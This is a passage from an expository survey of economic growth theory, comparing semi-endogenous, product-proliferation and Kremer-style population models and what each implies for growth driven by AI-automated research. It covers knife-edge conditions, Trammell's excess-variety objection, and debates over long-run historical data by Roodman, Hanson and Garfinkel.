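| 20 | 10% | 6.0 | 1.9% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 10% | 90 | 1.2% | 2.0 |
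| 100 | 10% | 8,100 | 1.04% | 2.07 |
| Long run | 10% | no limit | 1% | 2.1 |

Growth jumps to 10% in both economies. With β = 0, it stays there permanently. With β = 3.1, half of the increase is gone after three years, because the burst of discoveries uses up the easier ideas. Growth returns to 1% once the extra difficulty cancels the extra effort, which happens when *A*^3.1 is ten times as high as it would have been. Technology is then 10^(1/3.1) ≈ 2.1 times as high. If some work were duplicated, with λ = 0.5, growth would jump only to 3.2%, and technology would end up 1.45 times as high.

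Holding growth at 10% in the semi-endogenous economy would require research effort to grow by 31% every year. A population cannot grow that fast, though a stock of computers might for a time. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI adds to the research workforce once or makes it grow faster.

How quickly the jump fades depends on β. Jones calculates how long an economy growing at 2% takes to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1%. With β = 3 it takes 14 years, and with β = 0.2, his figure for computer chips, it takes 203. Repeating the tenfold experiment with β = 0.2 gives growth that is still 5.4% after 50 years, when technology is 22 times as high as it would have been. A forecaster with a horizon of a few decades can therefore be badly wrong with the right kind of model and the wrong β. (How economists measure β is a subject of its own, because the answer differs between industries.)

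### The need for an exactly linear equation

Romer's model requires β to be exactly zero, since growth otherwise fades or accelerates to infinity. Economists call a requirement that fails if the parameter changes at all a *knife-edge condition*. Growiec (2010), in *Knife-edge conditions in the modeling of long-run growth regularities*, points out that data could never show that such a condition holds exactly, since they cannot rule out a sufficiently small deviation.

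The objection is stronger against claims about growth continuing forever than against forecasts. If growth starts at 2%, it takes 5,000 years to halve when β is 0.01, and 5,000 years to become infinite when β is −0.01. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, accepts that a model of Romer's kind may describe the world reasonably well if β is close to zero, but he argues that the data put β well above zero. The same paper shows that models in which a larger economy spreads its research over more products also need a second parameter to take an exact value.

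Critics can raise the same objection to Jones's model. It doesn't need the exact condition on ideas, but it sustains growth indefinitely only because population grows exponentially, which also requires a linear equation. Births minus deaths must be proportional to population. If they were instead proportional to population raised to the power 0.99, the population growth rate would slowly fall toward zero, and so would income growth.

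Jones replies that population growth is a historical fact, so economists may take it as given and ask what it implies. He adds that reproduction is by nature proportional to numbers, because one cell becomes two and two become four. He finds no comparable reason for other quantities to grow this way. Robert Lucas, for example, built a model in which people's skills grow exponentially and could take the place of a growing number of researchers. For that to work, a child whose parents have twice the skills must learn twice as much from every hour of school. The model also implies that the long rise in schooling during the twentieth century should have steadily raised growth rates, but it did not do so.

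Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, doubted the biological argument. Growiec quotes him as writing that birth rates probably depend on population size, and that environmental and social pressures tend to produce population curves that level off. Growiec adds that biologists use such curves to describe isolated animal populations. The bacteria example supports Solow as much as Jones, since real colonies stop growing long before they weigh as much as the earth.

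Growiec also proves that any growth model that must produce a path of a shape fixed in advance, whether exponential or something slower, needs at least one knife-edge condition. The proof adds a tiny constant to the model's equations and shows that the chosen path no longer solves them. Replacing exponential growth with a more flexible pattern therefore changes the condition without removing it. Since all these models need such a condition, it is a poor reason to reject one in favour of another. Economists can only ask whether the condition is roughly true over the period they care about. The condition on population was roughly true during much of the twentieth century, and it is becoming less so.

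### If population stops growing

In the semi-endogenous model, growth fades towards zero if the number of researchers stays constant. Technology still rises without limit, but ever more slowly. If β = 3.1 and technology is growing at 1% a year when the number of researchers stops rising, its growth rate halves in 32 years and falls to 0.24% after a century. Technology is then 58% higher than at the start, compared with 172% if growth had stayed at 1%.

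If the number of researchers shrinks, technology approaches a ceiling. Jones calls this the "Empty Planet" outcome, in which living standards stagnate while the population vanishes. If technology initially grows at 1% a year and the number of researchers falls by 0.5% a year, then with β = 3.1 technology never exceeds 1.9 times its starting level. Romer's model, where β = 0, also has a ceiling, at 7.4 times the starting level.

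This is a real possibility, since women in high-income countries averaged 1.7 children from 2015 to 2020, below the two or slightly more needed to keep a population constant. Growth in research employment has already slowed in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 4.1% a year between 1981 and 2003 to 2.8% a year between 2003 and 2018. Including China and Russia removes most of the slowdown, but it is unclear how much of China's research in those years added to the world's knowledge rather than catching up with it.

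The model raises a puzzle about the past. If long-run growth depends on population, and population grows about 1% a year, then a λ/β of one third implies income growth of about 0.3% a year. Actual US growth has been 2%. Jones accounts for the difference since the 1950s as follows:

- a rising share of people in research added 0.7 percentage points;
- longer schooling added 0.5;
- better use of talent and other resources, including less discrimination against women and Black Americans, added 0.3;
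- a rising share of the population in work added 0.2.

All of these have limits. Jones (2002) notes that the share of American workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993, to just over 0.75%, and that the share of adults who had finished high school rose from under 25% in 1940 to over 80% in 1993. On this view, the steady 2% growth came from a long series of temporary boosts in close succession, and growth will slow when they run out.

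The 0.3% figure is much less certain than the direction. Jones calculates the contribution of research by assuming that λ/β is one third, and he describes this as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. If λ/β were two thirds, population growth would account for 0.7 points instead of 0.3. The boosts may also last a long time. Fewer than ten million of the world's more than seven billion people do research. Jones calculates that a sevenfold increase in researchers, as China, India and other countries develop, would eventually raise incomes by 91%. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) considers stagnation this century highly plausible for the same demographic reasons, but also considers growth above 30% a year plausible if AI can replace human workers. Both forecasts come from the same theory but assume different sources of future researchers.

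### How a wrong choice shows

In a forecast built on β = 0, growth tracks the number of researchers. A forecaster may make this assumption without mentioning β, by reasoning that ten times as many researchers will make progress ten times as fast from then on. Doubling research effort throughout the forecast tests for this assumption. If growth in the distant years also doubles, the forecast contains a strong scale effect. The same model, run from 1950, predicts a rise in growth that never happened.

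Mistaking a temporary jump in growth for a permanent one is harder to spot, because the early data seem to support it. In the semi-endogenous economy above, technology grows by an average of 6.4% a year in the first five years after the tenfold rise. Extending that average would put technology at 24 times its starting level after 50 years, but in the model it is 3.2 times as high. If the jump is temporary, the growth rate falls even though research effort stays at its higher level. This is already visible in the second year of the example. In real data, ordinary swings in growth or a research workforce that is still expanding could hide it for much longer.

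## Models in which a larger economy spreads research over more products

Jones explained steady growth by assuming that ideas get harder to find. A rival explanation keeps Romer's assumption that β is zero, but has a larger economy spread its extra researchers over more products instead of adding them to existing ones. Young's *Growth without Scale Effects* (1998) set out the first well-known model of this kind. Pietro Peretto, Elias Dinopoulos and Peter Thompson, and Peter Howitt published others in 1998 and 1999. Economists call these product-proliferation, Schumpeterian or second-wave models.

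### How size cancels out

Young took the idea from Seabury Gilfillan, a museum curator and historian of merchant ships. Gilfillan observed in 1935 that inventors often solve the same problem in several ways at about the same time. One book from 1901 described 20 devices that did the job of James Watt's "parallel motion", which guides the rod of a steam engine's piston. Another book listed 18 radically different methods of contraception. A larger market can pay for more of these alternatives. Buyers gain from the choice, but each alternative needs its own researchers to keep improving it.

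Let *M* be the number of products. The technology behind the average product improves at the rate

*g* = *ν* × (*R*/*M*)^λ,

so growth depends on research effort *per product*. The number of products depends on the size of the market, because every firm has to cover the fixed cost of developing and launching its product. When the population doubles, twice as many firms can cover that cost. Each ends up with the same sales as before, and so with the same reason to invest in improvement. Suppose an economy has a million researchers and 10,000 products, or 100 researchers for each. An economy twice the size has two million researchers and 20,000 products, which is still 100 for each, and grows at the same rate.

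The larger economy is still richer, because people benefit from variety. The size of this benefit depends on θ, the elasticity of substitution between products. Income per person is proportional to *M*^(1/(θ−1)), where *M* is the number of products, so with θ = 4, doubling *M* raises income by 26%. In Young's model, two identical countries that start trading with each other get this gain once, and their growth rates don't change. In Romer's model, their growth rates would double.

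Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, treat all these theories as special cases of one equation. In the notation used here, it is

*g* = *ν* × (*R*/*L*^κ)^λ × *A*^(−β),

where *L* is the population and κ (kappa) is the percentage rise in the number of products when the population is 1% larger.

| Family | κ | β | Long-run growth of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
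| Romer | 0 | 0 | Rises with research effort |
| Semi-endogenous | 0 | Above 0 | λ/β times population growth |
| Product proliferation | 1 | 0 | Depends on the share of people in research |

Semi-endogenous and product-proliferation models differ most in what they predict when the population stops growing. Economic growth fades away in the semi-endogenous model but continues in product-proliferation models as long as the same share of people does research. In the latter, population growth at rate *n* adds only *n*/(θ−1) to economic growth, through greater product variety. That is a third of a percentage point a year if *n* is 1% and θ is 4.

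The case in the last row of the table requires exactly κ = 1 and β = 0, which Jones calls a double knife-edge. Departures from κ = 1 matter less than departures from β = 0. If κ were 0.9 and λ were 1, doubling the population would raise growth from 2% to 2.14%, a change far too small to detect in historical data. But if β were 1, technology would improve ever more slowly, and in the long run only growing product variety would raise incomes.

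Young accepts that a scale effect of exactly zero is a special case but denies that it is an extreme one, since growth could also fall as the economy gets larger. Growth would fall if buyers with more products to choose from became less responsive to quality, because firms would then have less reason to improve it. If instead each new product makes the next one easier to invent, variety grows faster in a larger economy and the strong scale effect returns.

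### The tenfold rise in this family

In the earlier example, a tenfold rise in research effort permanently raised growth from 1% to 10% in the Romer economy, but in the semi-endogenous economy it only made technology 2.1 times as high. A product-proliferation model can give either result, depending on how the number of products changes. The table assumes that λ is 1, θ is 4 and the human population is constant.

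| Number of products | Research per product | Long-run growth | Long-run gain in level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 10 times as high | 10% | No limit |
| Rises 3.2-fold | 3.2 times as high | 3.2% | No limit |
| Rises tenfold at once | Unchanged | 1% | 2.2 times |
| Rises tenfold gradually (3.2-fold after seven years) | 10 times as high at first, then back to normal | 1% | 3.5 times |

The gradual case has the larger gain because each product has extra researchers while new products are still arriving.

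The theory does not determine which row applies to AI. In Ha and Howitt's model, the number of products can follow the population, the skilled workforce or the size of the market, which all grow at the same rate in the long run, but AI would make them diverge. If AI systems work only in laboratories, and the number of products depends on how many people there are to buy them, the first row applies and growth is permanently ten times as fast. If AI also multiplies the workforce that makes and launches products, the economy resembles one with ten times as many people, and the result is close to the third or fourth row.

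A forecast that relies only on the claim that "size cancels out" makes an unstated assumption about whether the number of products grows with population or with the number of researchers. A forecaster can identify the assumption by raising research effort in the model while holding population fixed. If growth rises and stays higher, the number of products in the model grows with population, not with the number of researchers.

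### What national statistics show

Both theories can account for steady growth. The semi-endogenous model requires research effort to have grown at a constant rate, while product-proliferation models require the *share* of resources devoted to research to have stayed constant.

Ha and Howitt compared these requirements with US data for 1950 to 2000. Productivity growth averaged 1.4% a year and had no trend. The growth rate of the number of scientists and engineers in research fell by more than two thirds, which in the semi-endogenous model should eventually have slowed productivity growth. US research spending stayed between 2.1% and 2.9% of GDP from 1957 to 2000. Ha and Howitt also fitted both models to data that ended in 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, and used them to forecast productivity up to 2000. The semi-endogenous model's errors were almost twice as large on average as the other model's,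 because it kept predicting a slowdown that did not happen.

The forecasts end in the middle of a boom, and US labour productivity grew about half as fast in the 2010s as it did between 1995 and 2004, according to the figures from Syverson given earlier. The slowdown may have come late, as it would if β is small enough for growth to adjust over decades. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that long lags could have hidden the relationship that the semi-endogenous model predicts.

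The result also depends on what counts as research. Space and defence projects made up more than half of US research spending in some years. Without them, research spending rises steadily as a share of GDP, and growth in the number of researchers no longer slows. Both changes favour the semi-endogenous model. Ha and Howitt prefer to include these projects because much of the computer and aircraft industries grew out of military research. They report that the product-proliferation model still forecasts better without these projects.

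Madsen (2008), in *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, ran similar tests on international data and found that productivity growth was related to the share of resources going into research, but hardly at all to the growth of research effort. This does not rule out the semi-endogenous model, because a rising research share temporarily raises growth in that model too.

*Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models* (Herzer, 2020), a review of 17 studies, is the most thorough criticism of these tests. Many of the studies support product proliferation, but Herzer finds at least one serious weakness in each. Several use interpolation to fill long gaps in the data on the number of researchers. Others count patents as ideas. By that measure, US output per worker should have grown 4.3% a year between 1980 and 2014, but it grew 1.6%.

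Another weakness is the statistical test for whether the research share merely fluctuates around a fixed level. Researchers roughly tripled as a share of US employment between 1950 and 1993, yet the standard version of the test classifies this share as stable. The share appears stable when the test takes one past year into account, the number the usual rules select, but not when it takes four. Herzer's own tests, on the United States and 19 other rich countries from 1980 to 2014, favour the semi-endogenous model. Thirty-five years is a short period for testing theories about the long run, so these results do not settle the dispute either, but they remove much of the apparent advantage of product proliferation.

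### Replacing exhausted products

Evidence on individual products looked more decisive. If larger economies don't grow faster because research effort per product stays constant, a constant number of researchers should keep improving a given product at a constant rate. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues showed in 2020 that, in one field after another, it instead takes more and more research to maintain the same rate of improvement.

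In *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) accept that ideas get harder to find for every product, but their model still produces steady growth. Established firms improve a product until it has no more room for improvement, and newcomers then replace it with a different product that can still be improved. These new products keep replenishing the economy's stock of possible improvements. Film cameras, for example, developed from simple boxes into sophisticated single-lens reflex cameras. As the room for improving film cameras ran out, digital cameras made new improvements possible in sensors and image processing.

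In the model, a new product starts somewhat below the average quality of existing ones, and its maker pays developers to improve it. At a random moment the possibilities for improvement run out, and its quality stops rising. The average keeps rising, so the product falls further behind until it leaves the market. New firms enter as long as the expected profit covers the cost of inventing a product, which keeps the number of products proportional to the population.

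The model reproduces US figures for the size and closure rate of business sites, which stand in for products. With the values this requires, a product can be improved for a little over four years on average. About 40% of products are still improving at any time, at 4.4% a year, and the rest stand still. These parts add up to growth of 2% a year:

- improvements to existing products contribute 1.78 percentage points;
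- new products, which start 13% below average quality, subtract 0.11;
- growing variety contributes 0.33.

If population growth fell from 1% a year to zero, economic growth would fall only to 1.78%. A 10% subsidy for improving existing products raises long-run growth by almost half a percentage point. The same subsidy for inventing new products lowers it by about 0.43 percentage points, because more firms then share the same market and each has less reason to improve its product. Aghion and colleagues present these figures as illustrations, not precise estimates.

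The result depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that the starting quality of new products rises in proportion to the average quality of existing ones. If new products always started at the same fixed quality, every improvement to a product would be lost when it disappeared, and the model would become semi-endogenous. Aghion and colleagues support the assumption with evidence that newer groups of American factories are more productive than older groups were. This shows that starting quality rises, but not that it rises in exact proportion to the average.

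The second assumption is that inventing a product always takes the same amount of labour. If the cost of inventing one rose faster than profits, the number of firms would grow more slowly than the population, each product would get more developers, and the strong scale effect would return. The number of US firms has grown about as fast as the population, which supports this assumption.

The model shows that falling research productivity within products does not by itself refute product proliferation. To tell the two theories apart, economists would need to know whether new kinds of product keep starting from a proportionally higher level without needing more research.

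### Trammell's objection: too much variety

Philip Trammell's *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) raises a different objection to these models. If having more products stops growth from accelerating, having fewer should make it accelerate.

These models are attractive because they make growth in each product depend on how many researchers work on it. If an economy discontinued half its products and moved their researchers to the other half, each remaining product would have twice as many researchers and, with λ = 1, would improve twice as fast. People would suffer a one-time loss of variety. The models also imply that better and more plentiful versions of the remaining products can make up for that loss, since otherwise a constant range of products could not support steady growth in living standards.

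Here is a worked example with θ = 4, λ = 1 and growth of 2% a year, compounded continuously.

| Products kept | Immediate fall in income | New growth rate | Years until income catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 21% | 4% | 11.6 |
| One in 10 | 54% | 20% | 4.3 |
| One in 100 | 78% | 200% | 0.8 |

The more products the economy gives up, the sooner it catches up and moves ahead. As the number of products it keeps approaches zero, so does the time until output becomes infinite. This holds even with the usual kind of diminishing returns. With λ = 0.5, the catch-up times are 28, 18 and 8.5 years, and they still shrink towards zero as the economy gives up more products.

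No economy could keep cutting product variety indefinitely to concentrate its research, because it has a finite number of products and an expert on tyres cannot start improving vaccines overnight. But Trammell calculates that, under standard assumptions, even a much smaller cut, a permanent return to the variety of the early modern period, would improve welfare as much as a hundredfold rise in income.

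Private firms would not concentrate research on a few products by themselves, because each needs its own product, protected by a patent or a trade secret, to earn back the cost of research. But a government could pay for research on a short list of existing products. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* points out that any country, large firm or philanthropist could have tried this at any time. It is hard to believe that they all missed such an opportunity. Trammell concludes that product proliferation is probably not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate.

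One possible defence is that people value variety more than the models assume, perhaps because they like to own unusual things. A stronger taste for variety would only delay the gain. With θ = 2, halving the number of products halves income, and the catch-up takes 35 years. Trammell also notes that even pencils, which few people buy to express themselves, come in many brands.

A more promising defence is that people tire of having more of the same products, so variety matters more as they get richer. The gains from specialising would then run out. But each further percentage increase in variety would also add more to measured GDP than the last, so steady growth would require another carefully chosen assumption, such as that the economy is worse at making each new product when it first appears than it was with the one before. Peretto's more recent models involve a similar trade-off. They avoid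 the exact parameter values that Jones objected to, but Trammell finds that they make the problem of excess variety worse.

### Young's way out and its cost

Young's original model avoids the unlimited gain because extra research on a single product quickly becomes almost useless. In each period, the labour a firm needs for development is

*f* × e^(*μ* × new quality/old quality),

where *f* and *μ* (mu) are constants. If *μ* is 3, doubling a product's quality within a period takes 20 times as much labour as leaving it unchanged, and tripling it takes about 400 times as much. Each equal step up in quality multiplies the labour required by 20. Moving researchers from discontinued products to the remaining ones therefore runs into steeply rising costs, and there is no route to infinite output.

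The market in Young's model still supplies too much variety. Firms ignore how their improvements help later researchers, so a planner would choose fewer products and improve each one faster. But the best number of products is above zero, and the best growth rate is finite.

Assuming such severely diminishing returns weakens the case for the theory. Trammell considers the assumption empirically questionable, and it almost removes the need for product proliferation to explain why a several-fold rise in the number of researchers did not raise growth. If extra researchers on a product achieve next to nothing, growth would have stayed nearly constant even with a fixed range of products.

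### What this family implies for automated research

Most forecasts of AI-driven growth use the semi-endogenous model, in which growth becomes hyperbolic once enough of the economy is automated. According to Trammell, growth in product-proliferation models can be slower or faster than this, depending on how they handle the problem of excess variety.

In the slower possibility, returns to research diminish so severely that no amount of it can raise the efficiency of producing any one thing by more than a certain percentage each year. Trammell finds this limit reasonable, since no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. AI systems that did only research could then raise growth only as far as the limit allows. Fully automating production would raise growth further, because robots would build more robots and get better at it every year.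 The rate at which they multiplied would itself grow exponentially, so output would grow double-exponentially at most.

For example, suppose the cap is 2% a year and a fully automated economy initially grows 10% a year. The growth rate itself then rises by 2% a year, from 10% to 10.2% in the first year, and reaches 20% after about 35 years and 40% after about 69. With a cap of 10%, it would double about every seven years. In both cases the growth rate rises without limit but remains finite at every date.

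In the faster scenario, the economy has always had far too many products. Human researchers work on separate products because each firm needs its own monopoly to get paid. Automated researchers might instead be able to coordinate and concentrate on a few products. Growth could then become extremely fast even if these systems could not build anything or copy themselves and were no more capable or numerous than human researchers were several generations ago.

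Trammell considers this second possibility much less plausible, for the same reason that the excess-variety argument counts against the models. It would mean that for generations nearly all research effort had gone into reinventing existing products, which widened choice only slightly. The opportunity would not have depended on AI either, since any government could have paid human researchers to concentrate their efforts in the same way.

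## Checking a model against the long history of growth

Several rival models reproduce the steady growth of the past 150 years, so that period cannot show which is right about acceleration. Earlier history is a harder test because it includes a time when growth sped up. If growth sped up because a larger economy produced more ideas, then this feedback has accelerated growth before. If the cause was something else, such as new institutions or new sources of energy, the long record is much weaker evidence that AI could make growth accelerate.

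### People, ideas and more people

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined two old arguments. The first is that a larger population contains more potential inventors. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until technology can feed no more people.

Kremer starts from a production function with land:

*Y* = *A* × *L*^(1−γ) × *T*^γ,

where *L* is population, *T* is a fixed amount of land and γ (gamma) is land's share of output. More people on the same land means less income for each. Population rises when income per person is above a certain level and falls when it is below, so income keeps returning to that level. Better technology therefore ends up as more people instead of richer people, and 1% better technology supports 1/γ% more of them. If γ is one third, a doubling of technology supports eight times the population.

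For research, Kremer first assumes that β is zero and that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so *g* = *ν* × *L*. Putting the two parts together gives

growth rate of population = (*ν*/γ) × *L*.

If the model is right, a population twice as large should grow at twice the rate. Kremer tested this on estimates of world population from one million BC, when there were perhaps 125,000 early humans, to 1990. In his main regression, each extra billion people is associated with annual population growth that is 0.524 percentage points higher (standard error 0.026). Population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates. The intercept is indistinguishable from zero, so the predictions below use only the coefficient on population.

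| Start of period | Population (millions) | Predicted growth (% a year) | Estimated growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.002 | 0.0045 |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 1.58 | 2.02 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 2.33 | 1.81 |

The fit is looser than the 92% suggests because the largest and fastest-growing populations, all recent, dominate it. When Kremer gives long periods more weight, the figure falls to 62%. When the data are divided into eleven periods of about 200 years each, the coefficient doubles to 1.11, partly because growth speeds up within such long periods. The relationship stays positive under all these changes, but its estimated size varies.

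Kremer also allows for ideas that get harder to find. With the full law of motion, population growth is proportional to *L*^(λ − βγ), so growth accelerates if the return to research, λ/β, exceeds land's share of output, γ. That threshold is low. Kremer calls one third a generous estimate of land's share, and uses one tenth as an example once he adds capital to the model. When AI does all the research on its own software, the return to research has to exceed 1. The threshold is higher because a 1% improvement in technology brings only 1% more potential inventors in the software loop, compared with 3% to 10% more in a Malthusian economy. Evidence that growth accelerated in the distant past therefore does not show that the software loop would accelerate too.

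Kremer rules out the alternative that technology sped up its own growth without any help from population. With land's share at one third, β would have to be about −3 to match the history, so each doubling of technology would make it grow eight times as fast. Kremer points out that technology roughly doubled after the Second World War without any such acceleration.

### Regions that lost contact

Rising seas at the end of the Ice Age, around 10,000 BC, flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. If population drives technology, the larger regions should then have advanced faster. Kremer compared the regions at about 1500, when Columbus's voyages had just restored contact. The figures in the last column assume that all regions started at the same population density. Kremer chose the one free number in that calculation to match the Old World.

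| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² | Predicted by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.03 |

Technology followed the same order as initial population. The Americas had cities and calendars, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order.

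This is better evidence than the world regression because it does not depend on population estimates for remote dates. It also counts against the idea that size has no effect on technological growth, at least before modern times. But there are only four or five regions, and a large landmass has other advantages, such as more species to domesticate. The model also fits the ranking of the regions better than the numbers. It predicts about a sixth of the Americas' actual density, and it requires an effect of population on growth six times as strong as in the main regression.

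### A random path to infinity

Kremer added random errors to an equation that otherwise runs like clockwork. In reality a plague that delays one invention also delays everything built on it. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, allowed for this by letting shocks feed into later growth. Leaving the shocks aside, the growth rate of world output in his model is

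*s* × *Y*^*B* + δ,

where *s* reflects how much output people reinvest and how productively, and δ (delta) is mainly depreciation. The exponent *B* measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate. It works like ε in the earlier test, so any positive value leads to infinity at a finite date.

Using data since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling the world economy raises the first term by 46%. When the model starts from 2019 output, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, give or take eight years. The probability that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. That probability assumes the equation is right, and recent data are evidence that it isn't.

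For each date, Roodman checked where actual output fell in the range the model predicted from the previous observation. In 1820, 1870 and 1913, output moved towards the top of the range. From 1960 it moved steadily lower in the range, because growth did not speed up as predicted. The pattern was even clearer when he fitted the model only to data from before each date. Both the Industrial Revolution and the modern slowdown look like more than random variation around one smooth acceleration.

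The projected date has also moved. When Roodman stops the data in 2000, the median is 2031. With data through 2019, it is 2047. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds similar instability further back. Growth between AD 0 and 500 extrapolates to infinity somewhere between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 to about 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 to the late twentieth century. A forecaster can check any such curve by refitting it without the last few decades of data. If adding those decades back makes the projected date later, growth is falling behind the curve.

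Roodman takes his model's prediction of infinite output as a sign of instability. When he adds natural resources that economic activity uses up, a simulated economy that was growing toward infinity collapses instead.

### Separate eras of steady growth

The same history can be described without continuous acceleration. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that the economy grew at a constant rate for a very long time, switched to a much faster constant rate, and later switched again. He fitted such eras to estimates of world output over two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998).

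| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

The average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for a hyperbolic curve, though the model with separate eras has more free parameters. The industrial era would reach its doubling time of 6.3 years only eventually, because in this fit the change from farming to industry is slow and was only half complete in 2020. At the halfway point, growth is the average of the two eras' rates, so the world economy would double every 12 or 13 years, but according to Roodman, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

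Hanson then estimated that a further era with a similar speed-up would have a doubling time between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, which he called "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision comes from having so few cases. Three eras contain only two speed-ups, and Hanson got a third by treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier era. His alternative fit adds up four exponential terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. It is almost as accurate, with an error of 1.8%, but puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to four years.

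The timing of the next era is no more certain. If the industrial era had multiplied output by as much as hunting or farming did, the next era would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Hanson also fit the three-era model to data up to 1900, and it predicted that output would rise 22-fold by 2000. Output actually rose 37-fold. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model* on Overcoming Bias, he still expected that within about a century the economy would be doubling every month or faster, but he conceded that data on the early eras are poor.

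### How much the early figures can bear

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel 2020) argues that the data on long-run growth are too poor to show whether growth accelerated steadily or went through a single transition around the Industrial Revolution. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book.

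The acceleration in early population growth depends heavily on the estimate for AD 1. In Kremer's data, population grew 0.037% a year from 10,000 BC to AD 1 and 0.073% a year from then until 1600, so the growth rate roughly doubled. If the world had 255 million people in AD 1 instead of 170 million, the two rates would be 0.042% and 0.047%, and the acceleration would nearly disappear. An error of that size (50%) is plausible, since the source Roodman uses for uncertainty gives a margin of 75% either way for that date.

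Kremer, Roodman and Hanson all rely, directly or through another economist's series, on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population, so their agreement does not amount to three independent confirmations.

Early figures for output are weaker still, because they include guesses about income. Hanson's come from the economist Brad DeLong, who took the relationship between income and population growth in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries and applied it to prehistory. Roodman assumes an income of $400 a year in 10,000 BC and has income rise in step with population between the few dates that have estimates. His series therefore shows income falling slightly after the Black Death, although historians think that survivors in Europe became richer. A curve fitted to such a series partly recovers the rule that filled the gaps. The remedy is to drop the filled-in points, refit,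 and see whether the result and its margin of error hold up. (Kremer points out that gaps filled by assuming constant growth would bias the result against acceleration, so the error can run either way.)

Garfinkel ran his own regression on population up to 1700. His range for the exponent that corresponds to *B*, about −0.2 to 0.5, includes zero, so the data are consistent with constant growth but also with a good deal of acceleration.

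Garfinkel doubts Kremer's explanation as well as the data. If population were the main driver, and ideas got only slightly harder to find, hunter-gatherers as numerous as people are today would soon innovate faster than modern economies do. He also notes that Kremer's model may stop predicting acceleration with a key parameter estimated from recent data. Growth accelerates in the model only if the exponent λ − βγ is positive. With λ = 1 and the modern US figure of β = 3.1, the exponent is −0.03 if land's share, γ, is one third, but 0.69 if it is one tenth.

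Christiano replied to Garfinkel that discarding the figures for AD 1 removes one piece of evidence for acceleration without adding any against it. He prefers the continuous model because it has fewer parameters and because growth kept rising after 1500, when the data improve. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting a few centuries would produce the same pattern, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas raised population during that period. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether growth rises in full proportion to size, even though any positive exponent on size leads to infinity, and Garfinkel accepted this objection.

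Roodman granted that growth may have risen in episodes, but that would not make another rise unlikely. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* observes that a history of separate eras raises the question of whether a still faster one will follow. Garfinkel agrees that two past jumps could justify odds above 50% for at least one more. The dispute is therefore mostly about when and why growth might rise again. The history is a reason to take acceleration seriously, but it is not enough to predict when acceleration would happen.

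### How the loop broke

Kremer's simple equation fails for recent decades. World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, according to Roodman's summary for Open Philanthropy. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from about five in the early 1950s to about two and a half in the late 2010s. Von Foerster's curve failed for the same reason.

Kremer's fuller model includes this change, known as the demographic transition. Population can grow only so fast, so once technology improves quickly enough, people no longer multiply fast enough to use up the gains, and income per person rises. Rising income leads parents to have more surviving children when incomes are low, but fewer when incomes are high, because time spent on children then costs more in lost wages and parents invest more in each child's education. Once incomes are that high, better technology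 no longer brings a larger population.

One set of parameters can therefore produce both acceleration and steady growth. Kremer's illustration uses λ = 1.2, β = 0.6 and a land share of one third. Before the transition, a doubling of technology led to eight times as many people, and technology then grew eight times as fast, even though new ideas had become harder to find. After the transition, a doubling of technology adds no people, so if the population is constant, technology growth falls by a third. If population grows 1% a year for other reasons, technology growth settles at λ*n*/β = 2% a year.

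Those values rest on the assumption that population growth alone explains modern progress. Charles Jones attributes most of it to temporary boosts, such as a rising share of people in research. The argument still holds with values closer to his. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a land share of one tenth, the exponent before the transition is 0.7, so growth still accelerates. After the transition, population growth of 1% sustains growth of only 0.33% a year.

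World population growth kept rising until 1968, but income per person in the United States had been growing at a steady 2% or so a year since about 1870. The broken feedback loop explains why growth stopped accelerating, but not why it became steady there a century earlier. Roodman regards that steadiness as the real puzzle because his equations produce constant growth only when some input grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. The older history matters for AI mainly because machines that do research could restore the link from output to researchers.

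### Growth in equal steps

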